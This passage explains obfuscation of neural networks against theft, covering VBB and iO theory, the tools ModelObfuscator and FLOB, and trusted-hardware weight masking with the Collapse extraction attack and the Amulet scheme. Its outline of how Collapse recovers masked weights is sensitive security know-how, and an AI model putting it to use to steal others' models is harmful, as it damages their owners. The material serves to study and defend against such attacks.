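If some family of networks has an exact VBB obfuscator, an efficient iO obfuscator can replace it, so there is no need to find the VBB obfuscator. An efficient iO obfuscator leaks no more than any equivalent program of the same size, and adding enough useless gates to the original network makes it the same size as the VBB-obfuscated one. The argument fails if the VBB obfuscator is only approximate, because its output then computes a different function from the original, and the iO guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function.

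### Networks that only generate samples

A different kind of tolerance remains open. Users of an image generator that turns random noise into pictures may care only that the pictures have the right distribution. An obfuscated version could then turn the same noise into a completely different picture from the original's and still be acceptable.

Barak and colleagues defined a VBB condition for such programs but did not know whether an obfuscator could meet it for all generators. In their definition, the adversary receives the obfuscated generator and outputs one bit, while the simulator may request random samples but cannot choose the noise.

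If one-way functions exist, obfuscation cannot meet a stronger condition, in which the adversary may output anything and the simulator's output must look the same. Suppose a generator outputs a random message together with a tag made with a secret key. The adversary outputs the generator's code, which can produce any number of tagged messages. A simulator that has seen 100 samples would have to write a program that does the same. Running that program until it had produced 101 different tagged messages would give at least one that wasn't among the samples, which would be a forgery.

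This possible escape doesn't extend to language models, because they respond to prompts. The main impossibility theorem also covers randomized programs that take an input, since deterministic programs are a special case of these.

### A working copy is still a copy

Even a perfect VBB obfuscator wouldn't stop the most obvious kind of theft. Someone who buys an obfuscated network has a program that does everything the original does, and they can run it without limit or give it to others. They can also train another network on its answers.

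VBB security would hide facts about the network that its answers don't reveal, such as its architecture. That could matter a great deal to a company with a secret technique. But a company that mainly wants to charge for each use, or to keep competitors from having an equally good network, needs some control over who can run the program.

### Obfuscation in software

Practical tools are offered without a claim of VBB security. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that protects networks inside mobile apps. The tool replaces informative layer names with random strings, moves the weights from the model file into the code that runs it, disguises the network's structure, and adds connections and layers that don't affect the result. In tests on 10 networks, it made files about 20% larger and had a negligible effect on speed.

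Hu and colleagues object that tools of this kind leave the data and operations exposed while the network runs, so an attacker can observe them. Their own tool, FLOB, disguises the arithmetic itself. It replaces simple operations with more complicated ones that give the same result. For whole numbers, for example,

$$x-y=(x\oplus y)-2(\lnot x\wedge y),$$

where the operations ⊕ (XOR), ¬ (NOT) and ∧ (AND) apply to each bit. With x = 5 and y = 3, or 101 and 011 in binary, the right side is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2.

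Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, to which such identities don't apply. FLOB therefore converts them to large whole numbers, does the disguised calculation without intermediate rounding, and converts the result back. Representing every single-precision number this way takes 278 bits per number instead of 32.

Hu and colleagues tested FLOB on five vision networks and two language networks. A standard analysis tool identified only 4.51% of the operations on average, 32.82 percentage points less than with existing protection. Hu and colleagues say obfuscation is meant to make reverse engineering harder, not to prevent it altogether.

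Both tools give the attacker a complete program, so the impossibility theorems apply to them, and no improved version could achieve VBB security for every network. The theorems don't establish how much work it takes to break either tool on an ordinary network, and an experiment with current analysis tools can't show how well either would resist better ones.

### Masking weights with trusted hardware

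Another approach keeps part of the program away from the attacker. Many processors contain a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area meant to be unreadable even to the device's owner. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone are examples.

Running the whole network inside the trusted area solves the problem in principle, because the owner can then only submit inputs and see outputs, which is exactly oracle access. The impossibility theorems don't apply because the attacker never has the complete code, and the attack on obfuscated circuits has to process every gate.

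Trusted areas have little memory and are much slower than graphics processors, so designers leave the large matrix multiplications to the graphics processor and disguise the weights beforehand. If a layer multiplies an input X by a matrix W, the graphics processor receives a masked matrix W̃ and computes XW̃, which the trusted area then turns into XW.

Adding a completely random matrix R to W would hide W well, but to remove the mask the trusted area would have to compute XR. This takes as much work as computing XW in the first place. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that many existing schemes instead combine four kinds of mask that are cheap to remove:

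- changing the order of the columns;
- multiplying each column by a secret number;
- adding a matrix with only a few non-zero entries;
- adding a *low-rank* matrix, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one.

Removing a rank-16 mask from a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 1/128 as many multiplications as computing the original layer.

To see how the first two masks work, suppose W has the columns (1, 3) and (2, 4). The trusted area multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 3, then swaps them, which gives (6, 12) and (2, 6). For the input (1, 1), the graphics processor returns 18 and 8. The trusted area swaps these back and divides them by 2 and 3 to get the correct results, 4 and 6.

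The masks change each column's length and position but not its direction. For example, if a mask turns (2, 4) into (6, 12), the second entry is still twice the first. Companies often start from a public network and train it further on private data, which may change the columns only slightly. An attacker can then compare the columns' directions with those in the public network to work out which column is which.

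The other two masks don't remove this clue either. A matrix with few non-zero entries leaves most of each column unchanged. A low-rank matrix affects only a few directions and leaves the rest of the column visible.

Zhou, Li and colleagues turn these observations into an attack called Collapse. Many schemes change their masks every few rounds, so the attacker records several masked versions of the same weights. The attack first puts their columns in the same order. It then combines the versions to remove the low-rank mask and locate the entries that the sparse mask has changed. Finally, it corrects the remaining errors by training the resulting network on answers from the protected one, typically using less than 1% as much data as the original training set.

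The attacker needs only a network that performs about as well as the original, not its exact weights. Collapse produced accurate copies of networks protected by earlier defences. Zhou, Li and colleagues identify a weakness shared by three schemes published in 2025, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO.

They also propose two more masks, one that mixes columns together and one that alters both rows and columns. In tests on four networks with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, these masks reduced the average accuracy of the stolen copies to what an attacker could achieve without seeing any weights. But they tested the new masks only against the existing version of Collapse, not against an attack designed to defeat them, and do not claim that the masks are secure in general.

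Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, also mask both sides of each matrix, but their main aim is to use the trusted area less often. Earlier schemes that mask the weights typically return to the trusted area at every layer. In Amulet, the trusted area masks the input once, the graphics processor runs the entire masked network, and the trusted area unmasks the final result, so there are two exchanges regardless of the number of layers.

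Units such as max(0, z) don't work properly on masked numbers, so Amulet expands their inputs into larger matrices, shuffles and processes these, and then shrinks the results. On networks ranging from the image classifier ResNet-18 to the language model GPT-2, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected network. Running everything inside the trusted area took eight to nine times longer than Amulet.

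Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the masked network reveals no information about the original weights. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the masked network isn't a complete program. Without the trusted area, an attacker can neither prepare a normal input for it nor read its output. For the same reason, the masked network doesn't work when copied to another device, whereas a VBB-obfuscated program would.

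All of this depends on the contents of the trusted area staying secret. Zhou, Li and colleagues exclude attacks on the hardware, such as those that infer secrets from a processor's timing or power use. Mao and colleagues likewise assume that nobody can see inside the trusted area, and they don't try to stop attackers from training a copy on the network's outputs. They aim to ensure that an attacker learns no more than queries reveal, which is also the goal of VBB security.
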